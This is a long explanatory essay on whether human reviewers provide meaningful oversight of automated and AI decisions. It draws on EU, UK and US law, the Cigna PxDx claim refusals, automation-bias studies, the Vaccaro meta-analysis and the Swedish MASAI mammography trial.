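Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a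 crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border work.

Article 26 requires the deployer, which would be the bank or the benefits office, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

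These articles require much more than a signature, but they don't fully address what went wrong in the first benefits office. Neither sets a minimum time per case or forbids managers to count disagreement with the model against a caseworker. A court may one day interpret "support" to include time. Because Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, an office where nobody has ever overridden the system could comply with it on paper.

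The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, people in the EU who want to challenge an automated refusal depend mainly on Article 22.

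### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

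The Act also relaxed the old prohibition. Organisations may now take most significant decisions without a human, provided that they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

The Act does not define "meaningful". With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations stating that certain cases do or do not involve meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to tighten the test or to declare a quick click sufficient. The Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, so a person on the loop who never steps in would satisfy this test.

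Guidance fills in some of the detail. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local-government technology office and a law firm, says review must be timely and competent and "more than a token gesture". *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, applies the test to hiring software that scores candidates. If recruiters look only at the high scorers, no human has been involved in rejecting the others, so the review has to cover everyone. Having experts help configure the model is not enough either, because shaping a system is different from reviewing its decisions.

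In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found the law too weak in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, its report on an inquiry that received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions of oral evidence. The committee had heard of systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and of others that profile prisoners in ways that harm Black and minority ethnic people most. It concluded that the mere presence of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

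That comes close to asking for a reviewer who is not of the loop. Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on an independent judgement in the time available. The committee's demands are not law, though. It called for an AI Bill and a single regulator, and the government had two months to respond.

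### How adding a reviewer can remove protection

If a UK bank refuses a loan by software alone, it must tell the applicant about the automated decision and give her a way to respond, reach a human and contest it. If an officer confirms each refusal, and the officer's involvement counts as meaningful, those four safeguards no longer apply. The applicant still has general data protection rights, such as access to her data.

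A bank may pass off a nominal reviewer as a meaningful one. That is already unlawful, but an applicant who gets an ordinary letter can't tell that the officer spent two seconds on her file. Applicants can also go unprotected when the bank is honest. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards don't extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. An officer might spend ten careful minutes on a file and still be swayed by a faulty score. Huq also examines the *Tameside* duty, named after a 1970s case, which requires public officials to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. This duty may help people challenge a public body's decision, but it doesn't help against a private bank.

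The trouble arises because rights depend on whether a human was involved, a yes-or-no question, while a score can influence a decision to any degree. Colorado takes a different approach. Its attorney general adopted rules on automated decisions in November 2026, and they take effect in January 2027. Under these rules, a score is presumed to have materially influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the process. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains that employers can rebut this presumption with evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how long the recruiter had and whether they had the authority to disagree. A nominal reviewer would then be of little use to the employer. The evidence would also have to come from the employer, who has the records, rather than from a rejected candidate.

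California's No Robo Bosses Act, signed on 30 September 2026, stays closer to the European model. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and if they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate its output. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) objects that the reviewer may have only the system's own numbers to check that output against. For example, a warehouse supervisor who confirms that a worker's logged rate was below target has corroborated the log but may still not know why the worker was slow.

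Other American bills differ in the human role they require. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* found that their terms include "oversight", "meaningful review", "affirmative review" and "involvement", and that some bills require a human to make the final decision while others only forbid relying solely on AI. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that one of the UK committee's proposals is for organisations to disclose and explain any AI system with significant effects on people. An applicant would then learn about the score whether or not an officer had seen it.

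### Ben Green's two charges

Even a perfectly worded rule works only if people can do the job it gives them. Ben Green tested whether they can in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), for which he read 41 policies from around the world that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials remain free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require that human input be "meaningful".

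Green first argues that officials cannot reliably do what these policies expect, which is to notice when an algorithm is wrong and override it only then. He draws on earlier experiments and field studies to argue that they often follow bad advice, and that many of their overrides replace good advice with something worse. If he is right, neither guaranteeing officials discretion nor explaining how the algorithm works ensures better decisions.

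His second charge is that oversight policies do harm by making flawed systems acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a biased or inaccurate model by saying that a human makes the final decision. The policy then reassures people without protecting them, and shifts responsibility from the people who chose the system to the officials who use it. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, cites human involvement as a key safeguard when it uses automation to detect benefit fraud. How reassuring this is should depend on what its caseworkers can see and do.

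The first charge depends on how well people catch a machine's mistakes, which studies can measure. The second is harder to test, because reading policies shows what their drafters assumed, but not whether agencies bought worse software as a result. It also depends on what an agency would have done without the promise of a reviewer. If it would have run the same model with nobody watching, even a weak reviewer may help a few people. But if it bought the model because a reviewer was promised, the people it affects would be better off without the promise. Green would require agencies to justify both the algorithm and the proposed oversight before using either.

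### 1.2 seconds per claim

A case from American health insurance shows that a person can sign off on a decision after very little review. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported it in March 2023 for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*.

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check the test or treatment on each claim against a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay for it. Claims that didn't match went into a batch for refusal, which one of the company's doctors signed off without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way and took an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

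One of the refusals went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose own physician had ordered a vitamin D blood test. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary and left him with a bill of about $350. He appealed, and months later an outside reviewer found in his favour. In an internal document, Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that used no AI and sped up payment for routine tests. It also said the tool never stopped anyone from getting care, because it reviewed claims after treatment. The point about AI is fair but makes little difference to the patient, since a list of codes can limit the evidence a doctor sees and set the pace of review as firmly as a neural network can. The figures show that no doctor had judged whether a particular patient needed the test, although many US states require insurers'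 doctors to do so. They don't show how many refusals were wrong, and perhaps most of the tests did fall outside the policy.

The doctors had the medical training a reviewer needs and, on paper, full authority over each claim. But they lacked the time to use either, and the batch screen showed them no medical history. Fixing only one of these problems would have done little, as in the first benefits office.

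A reviewer also needs to be able to disagree or work slowly without being punished. In 2024, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published the account of Debby Day, a former medical director in another part of Cigna, who reviewed cases that nurses had prepared. She said that managers tracked her speed on a dashboard and threatened to fire her because she took too long checking the nurses' work. Cigna said it expected its doctors to review cases thoroughly and independently. A doctor who hears that in training but then sees herself ranked last for speed will probably conclude that speed matters more.

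Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in a federal court in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to proceed. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed professional may refuse or delay care as medically unnecessary. That rule alone would not have changed the PxDx refusals, because licensed doctors had signed all of them. The more useful part of the law requires the professional to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. A regulator can check this against the system's logs, because a review time of 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical history.

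### The MABA-MABA trap

Lawmakers often call for a human reviewer because they have a sensible view of what people and machines each do well. Machines are fast and consistent, while people understand context and notice the unusual. Engineers have listed such strengths since the 1950s, under headings such as "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). It seems to follow that a machine and a person together will have the strengths of both.

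Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers see something an algorithm can't do and add a human to make up for it, but forget that the combination is a new system with its own faults. The person may defer to the machine, lose practice or get cases too fast to think them through, and policymakers miss these weaknesses when they look only at what people do well alone.

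Suppose a caseworker working alone would miss 10 of every 100 mistakes. A lawmaker who adds her to the process may expect only 10 of the model's 100 wrong suspensions to get through, but that assumes she examines every case. If her targets lead her to confirm 90% of the model's flags without looking, and she misses a tenth of the mistakes in the cases she does examine, the formula for wrongful suspensions gives 100 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or 91, even though her ability hasn't changed.

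Crootof and colleagues want regulators to state what the person in the loop is there for, and then to regulate the whole system so that the person can do it, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors. They don't argue for or against human involvement in general. They identify nine roles for the person, one of which is fixing errors. The table applies these roles to the benefits office.

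| Role | What the caseworker is there for | What she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To catch errors, bias and unusual cases | Time, and evidence the model lacks |
| Resilience | To keep payments going when the system fails | Practice at working without it |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | An understanding of how the case was decided |
| Dignitary | To treat the claimant as a person | Contact with the claimant |
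| Accountability | To answer for the outcome | Enough control to make that fair |
| Stand-in | To represent human values, or show that someone is involved | For show, only her presence |
| Friction | To slow the process down | A pace she can set |
| "Warm body" | To keep a human job in existence | A post |
| Interface | To help people deal with the system | Knowledge of it, and some power to act |

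These roles can conflict. A caseworker who explains the system's decisions all day may get so good at defending them that she stops looking for mistakes. A caseworker who slows the process will annoy a manager who hired her to keep it moving. When a law requires only "human involvement", an organisation can comply by filling whichever role is cheapest, such as the stand-in.

### The moral crumple zone

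If nobody has defined the reviewer's role, people tend to define it after something goes wrong, when they are looking for someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

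One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. Its indicator light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Because another instrument suggested there was too much water, the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

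Early explanations put much of the blame on human error. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the operators had made serious mistakes, but it also criticised their training, the confusing control room and the industry's failure to pass on the lessons of a similar valve fault at another plant eighteen months earlier. The operators had authority over the reactor, but other people had decided what information the control panel would show them.

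The concept applies only where blame exceeds control, so someone has to find out how much control the operator had. A caseworker who has an hour to spare and ignores a claimant's documents deserves criticism. But if she has only four minutes, a risk score and a list of deposits, the managers who arranged her work that way bear most of the responsibility.

Blame can also pass down a chain of companies before it reaches the reviewer. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less able to find the faults. A deployer can then blame the employee who clicked "confirm", though this doesn't always work. Cigna refused claims under individual doctors' names, but once reporters had internal records of the seconds spent on each claim, public criticism and the lawsuit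 mainly targeted the company. Such records may protect a reviewer better than any statement that she "remains responsible", provided that people outside the company can obtain them.

### The case for a named person

One could conclude from Green's and Elish's arguments that organisations should take the reviewer's name off the letter and admit that a machine decided. That would be more honest than a fictional review, but people subject to a decision would lose a named official whom they can ask for reasons, complain about or call before a tribunal. People hold one another to account to get things a model cannot give, such as an admission of a mistake, an apology or a promise to act differently.

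Accountability in this sense requires the official to have some understanding and control, but not to be more accurate than the machine. Crick cites a philosophical account by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in which a system's behaviour must be traceable to people who can understand their role and bear responsibility for the consequences. A doctor who signs refusals in batches is easy to trace but cannot explain any of them. There is no reason for the letter to name only the doctor when an executive who chose the batch system can explain a good deal.

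Another argument for human review appeals to dignity. Someone about to lose her income may reasonably want another person to hear her first, even if the decision stays the same. A hearing acknowledges that she is more than a set of bank records. Accuracy figures can't refute this argument, because it concerns how an office should treat people while it decides, but they do limit how far it can justify human review. If review led to many more wrongful suspensions, most claimants would probably give up the hearing to keep their money. An office could also offer them a conversation without letting the official override a more accurate result.

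The presence of a person also doesn't guarantee respectful treatment. *De la pantomime du contrôle humain* (Guillaud, 2026) recounts what the researcher Antonio Aloisi experienced at an airport after an airline's algorithm had sold more tickets than there were seats. The staff there to help the remaining passengers gave the two free seats to the first two names on the waiting list, without considering anyone's circumstances. Aloisi described the human in this loop as a spokesperson for the algorithm's law. A polite employee of that kind would do little for the claimant whose brother is repaying a loan. She needs someone who can hear about the loan and restart her payments.

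## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

People miss many of a machine's mistakes, especially rare ones, and they also overturn some correct results. In experiments, people helped by an AI usually do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Much depends on how they divide the work, and a large trial of breast screening in Sweden found an arrangement that did better than radiologists working without AI.

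### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process tends to leave people with the tasks they do worst. She was writing about the operators of industrial plants. Designers often see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and has to watch the automatic system in case it fails.

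If the automation fails, the operator must take over, which is harder than running the plant by hand every day. Skills fade without practice, and an operator who has spent months watching may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. The operator also needs more skill than usual, because an emergency calls for unusual actions.

Citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 work on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, an effect known as vigilance decline. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

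Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in asking the operator to check the computer at all, which she called "an impossible task". A plant's owners install the computer because it controls the process better than the operator does. It considers more factors and works faster, so the operator can't follow its calculations as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the operator's judgement wasn't good enough to control the process, it is unclear why that judgement should decide which results are acceptable.

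That claim is too strong when applied to some reviewers. Bainbridge's operators mostly read the same instruments as the computer, whereas a caseworker who phones a claimant can discover a mistake without being able to redo the model's calculation. A caseworker with a new case every four minutes is also busier than someone watching a quiet control panel. But like the operator, she may be looking for something that rarely occurs.

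### Looking for something rare

Breast screening is a good place to study how rarity affects detection, because later diagnoses reveal which cancers the radiologists missed. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined 758 old mammograms from a Stockholm hospital, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. In the original screening, where only a few women in a thousand had cancer, the hospital's radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers. Three other radiologists then read the same images as a single batch, in which half the women had cancer, and caught 81%. Nobody had told these three the proportion, but the researchers think they gradually sensed it.

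The study radiologists also raised far more false alarms. They correctly cleared 67% of healthy women, compared with 98% in the original screening. They seem to have become readier to call something suspicious, not just better at seeing cancer. In an ordinary screening programme, this would be a poor trade-off. Among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, screening at the study radiologists' rates would find 49 cancers instead of 37, but would recall about 3,300 healthy women for further tests instead of 200.

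This effect comes from what people expect to find, whereas vigilance decline builds up during a session. A caseworker who has found nothing wrong with the last two hundred recommendations will probably need stronger evidence to question the next one, even at the start of the day. Rarity may not explain the whole gap between 61% and 81%, though, because the study radiologists were different people, they had no earlier images to compare, and no patient depended on their answers.

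### Automation bias

An alert reviewer can still be misled by a machine's answer. To test this, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

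Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 80% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) cautions that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that the readings had no consequences. The experiment shows that wrong advice can sway even experts, but not how often this happens in a working clinic.

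People can also be misled when a machine fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its cases contained an unusual number of errors. If the pattern holds, reviewers who see a machine's output may miss about twice as many of its mistakes as those who don't.

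Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found something similar when their three radiologists read the same batch again six weeks later, this time with a commercial AI system. The radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found before, and found 16 they had missed before. They also cleared 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%. Nearly all the assessments they changed went from "suspicious" to "not suspicious". One radiologist dropped 102 suspicions after seeing the AI's assessment and added four. The radiologists dropped suspicions based on subtle signs, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, more readily than those based on obvious ones. Average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13.

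The AI in that study had been set up for ordinary screening, where almost everyone is healthy and dropping a weak suspicion is usually correct. It shifted the radiologists' decisions towards the same balance between missed cancers and false alarms. That shift is a harmful bias only if the balance is wrong for their patients.

Experience seems to protect people to some extent. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI but only 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without the AI. These percentages are based on just 30 readings for each group. In the mammogram experiment,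 experience did not fully protect even the very experienced radiologists.

People can recognise the right answer and still not act on it, a failure that a test of whether they can spot errors would miss. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of trainee doctors in breast imaging, a language model gave a wrong estimate of risk in some cases. In 19.4% of those where the trainee still chose the correct BI-RADS category, the trainee changed the plan for the patient to fit the wrong estimate.

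Training in the weaknesses of AI may not be enough to help people catch its mistakes. Sánchez reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done. In another experiment, physicians did about equally badly whether the same wrong advice was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Some automation bias is probably the ordinary habit of trusting a confident adviser when the answer is uncertain.

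### The arithmetic of review

The earlier formula for wrongful suspensions counted only the mistakes that a caseworker lets through. She can also create new ones, by overturning results that were right. Suppose a machine is wrong in a share *p* of all cases. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *d* of the wrong results, and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct ones. For each case, on average, review removes *p* × *d* errors and adds (1 − *p*) × *f*. It therefore improves accuracy only if

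*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

If a machine is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases, it makes 200 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of them corrects 120 and leaves 80. If she also overturns 3% of the 9,800 correct results, she adds 294 errors, and the total rises from 200 to 374. Even if she caught all 200 of the machine's errors, the 294 she added would remain.

The reviewer here adds more errors than she removes, because correct results outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. Most managers would still be happy with her record, since she catches most errors and leaves 97% of correct results alone. The more accurate the machine, the higher this ratio of correct to wrong results, and the fewer correct results she can overturn before she does more harm than good. In the table, her ability stays the same and only the machine changes.

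| Machine's error rate (*p*) | Errors in 10,000 cases without review | Errors with review (*d* = 60%, *f* = 3%) | Highest *f* at which review does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 670 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 500 | 485 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 200 | 374 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 337 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 304 | 0.06% |

Put more simply, review improves accuracy when more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. In the example, she overrides the machine 414 times and is right 120 times, or 29%. An organisation can estimate this percentage by having someone re-examine a sample of overrides, even if it doesn't know how often the machine is wrong.

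At the error rates above, a reviewer who confirms every case unread leaves fewer errors than one who conscientiously reviews them all. Her review is worthless, but the total stays at the machine's 200 errors. If she instead confirms a random half of the cases unread and reviews the rest, she corrects 60 errors and adds 147, half as many of each as in a full review, for a total of 287. Pressing reviewers to disagree more often would not help unless they had better reasons to disagree.

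Choosing the right cases for her to review can help a great deal. Suppose the office can identify 600 doubtful cases that contain 100 of the 200 errors, and sends her only those. She corrects 60 errors but wrongly overturns 3% of the 500 correct results, which adds 15 new errors, so the total falls from 200 to 155. Doubtful cases are harder, so she might wrongly overturn 10% of the correct results, but even then the total would fall to 190.

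Errors often differ in how much harm they do, which the analysis so far leaves out. Missing a cancer, for instance, is much worse than calling a healthy woman back for another scan. In the first example, review would be worth having if a machine error did at least two and a half times as much harm as a wrongful override. A benefits office could decide that stopping an honest claimant's income is worse than paying a dishonest one for another month. It should decide this before setting reviewers' targets, because the decision determines how willing they should be to override the model.

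### The Vaccaro meta-analysis

Experiments suggest that the unfavourable result of this arithmetic is common. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together did a task. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, much as the loan officer does.

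The 106 experiments yielded 370 effect sizes. To compare scores from different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On the measures the researchers chose, people with AI did clearly better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

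The average does not show the large differences between tasks and between partners. Every figure in the table compares the human-AI combination with whichever of the two performed better alone.

| Kind of experiment | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
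| Human better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 of the effect sizes came from them, but the difference between that gain and the loss on decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks are easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea while the machine fills in the routine parts. In the decision tasks, the person and the machine usually each worked out a complete answer, and the person then chose between them. Reviewing a machine's recommendation is this kind of decision task.

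One set of experiments shows how much a person's own ability matters. The researchers used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People alone identified 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly. With the AI they reached 69%, which was less than the AI's own score, so their changes did more harm than good even though the AI's 27% error rate left plenty to correct. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, which fits these results.

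The data don't support Wilson and colleagues' inference from this pattern that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The loss is relative to the AI working alone, and a better AI raises that standard. Compared with people alone, the combinations gained most where the AI alone outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.74). A better model can therefore improve the joint result and still leave it further below what the model would have achieved by itself. Wilson and colleagues have better support for their claim that a human in the loop does not by itself ensure accuracy.

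The 2024 analysis is limited because its results varied widely between experiments, and most came from tasks researchers had designed for study, not from workplaces. Average accuracy also gives equal weight to trivial and disastrous errors. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that including a person may be worthwhile, even if this lowers average accuracy, when that person prevents rare but extremely harmful errors.

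Few of its experiments involved chatbots, because most were done too early. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, and AI agents carry out and update the review. By 26 October 2026 it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The second comparison uses only 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI by itself. The review accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models in it must be older than those people now use. Newer models more often outperform the person, and the earlier analysis found that combining the two led to losses in such cases.

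AI agents could misread a paper, so the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent from a different model family found no wrong figures in another 30. The researchers regard this as a sanity check and want larger, independent audits. The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

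Sánchez reviews a trial with the older model GPT-4 that illustrates the averages. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, and half of the physicians had access to the model. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those without access, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why access helped the physicians so little, but they may have asked the model poor questions or dismissed good answers that contradicted their first impression. Some people conclude from results like these that we should defer to the machine.

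### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together on real decisions comes from the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, then helped them examine it.

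In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 but did not recall or clear anyone itself. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read the 7% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but the software hid these marks at first, and radiologists were told to switch them on only at the end of their reading. In the roughly 1% of cases with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was obviously false.

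| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The two shares at the foot of the table come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, and it did show that.

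Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only about 11. The next screening would probably have found many of the others at a later stage, so finding them earlier is a benefit. Some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade tumours most likely to be harmless, but Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

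Several features of the arrangement probably contributed, although the trial only tested them together. The AI directed the radiologists' effort to where it could do the most good. It gave 3,800 mammograms the top score, and even if all 338 cancers had been among them, more than nine in ten of these women would have been free of cancer. The radiologists therefore had many false alarms to correct, which made their review more likely to improve the results. They corrected many of them, recalling only 39% of the women in the extra-high-risk group despite the instruction to recall unless the finding was obviously false.

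The radiologists also had to look at each image before they saw the marks, so they had their own view to compare with the AI's. But Hernström and colleagues intended the risk scores to influence them. They wanted a "beneficial bias", in which a high score would make radiologists more alert to cancer and a low score would make them less likely to recall a healthy woman. This relies on the effect of expectation that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues measured.

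The radiologists were also well suited to the job. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience of screening, and follow-up tests showed them which of their suspicions had been right. Sánchez suggests another reason AI helps more with images than with open-ended diagnosis: a radiologist can check a mark by looking at one spot, but checking a fluent written diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. No study has tested this directly.

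The MASAI result is consistent with the meta-analyses, which also find a gain when radiologists with AI are compared with radiologists without it. No group of women in the trial had their mammograms read by the AI alone, so it shows that the AI helped the radiologists but not how much the radiologists helped the AI. Other studies suggest that the AI would have performed well alone. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system detected 54% of cancers in past NHS mammograms, against 44% for the first human reader, and cleared almost as many healthy women. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports a Spanish study in which no radiologist read the mammograms that the AI rated as low risk, about two-thirds of the total. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women,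 though recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. The Swedish radiologists in MASAI may have helped most with the mammograms that the AI rated as high risk.

### When does review add accuracy?

A reviewer is most likely to improve on a machine if she has relevant information that it lacks, as the caseworker does after phoning the claimant, or if she is better at that kind of case. Like the people judging hotel reviews, a reviewer without either advantage has no reliable way to tell the machine's mistakes from its successes.

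The cases she sees must also contain enough mistakes to be worth her attention, as the high-risk mammograms did. But sorting cases this way means she can't correct mistakes in the ones that never reach her. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers did, they found it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses had been dealing with the alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could have seen the overall pattern. Somebody has to examine a random sample of the cases the machine did not flag, and do so again as conditions change. When the NHS sites tried Google's system on current patients, the mix of cases had shifted and the threshold for flagging a mammogram needed resetting.

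The reviewer also needs a practical way to check each result, enough time to use it, and feedback on whether she was right. Radiologists get this feedback from biopsy results, but a loan officer doesn't learn whether the applicants she refused would have repaid, so years of experience may make her more confident without making her more accurate. Her bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse to see how many repay.

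An organisation can test whether its reviewers meet these conditions by having someone with more time and better evidence re-examine two samples of their work. A sample of overrides shows whether the reviewers correct more mistakes than they make, and a sample of confirmed recommendations shows the mistakes they let through. An office that audits only overrides could conclude that its reviewers are excellent because they override the model twice a year and are right both times, even if they miss many other mistakes.

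## What happens when the machine works faster or longer than people can follow?

Some machines produce recommendations faster than one person can check them, and others work alone for so long that nobody follows each step. An organisation can then add reviewers or ask people to approve something larger than a single step or recommendation, such as a plan or a finished piece of work. The main problem is speed in military targeting and duration with AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by choosing their own next actions.

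### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

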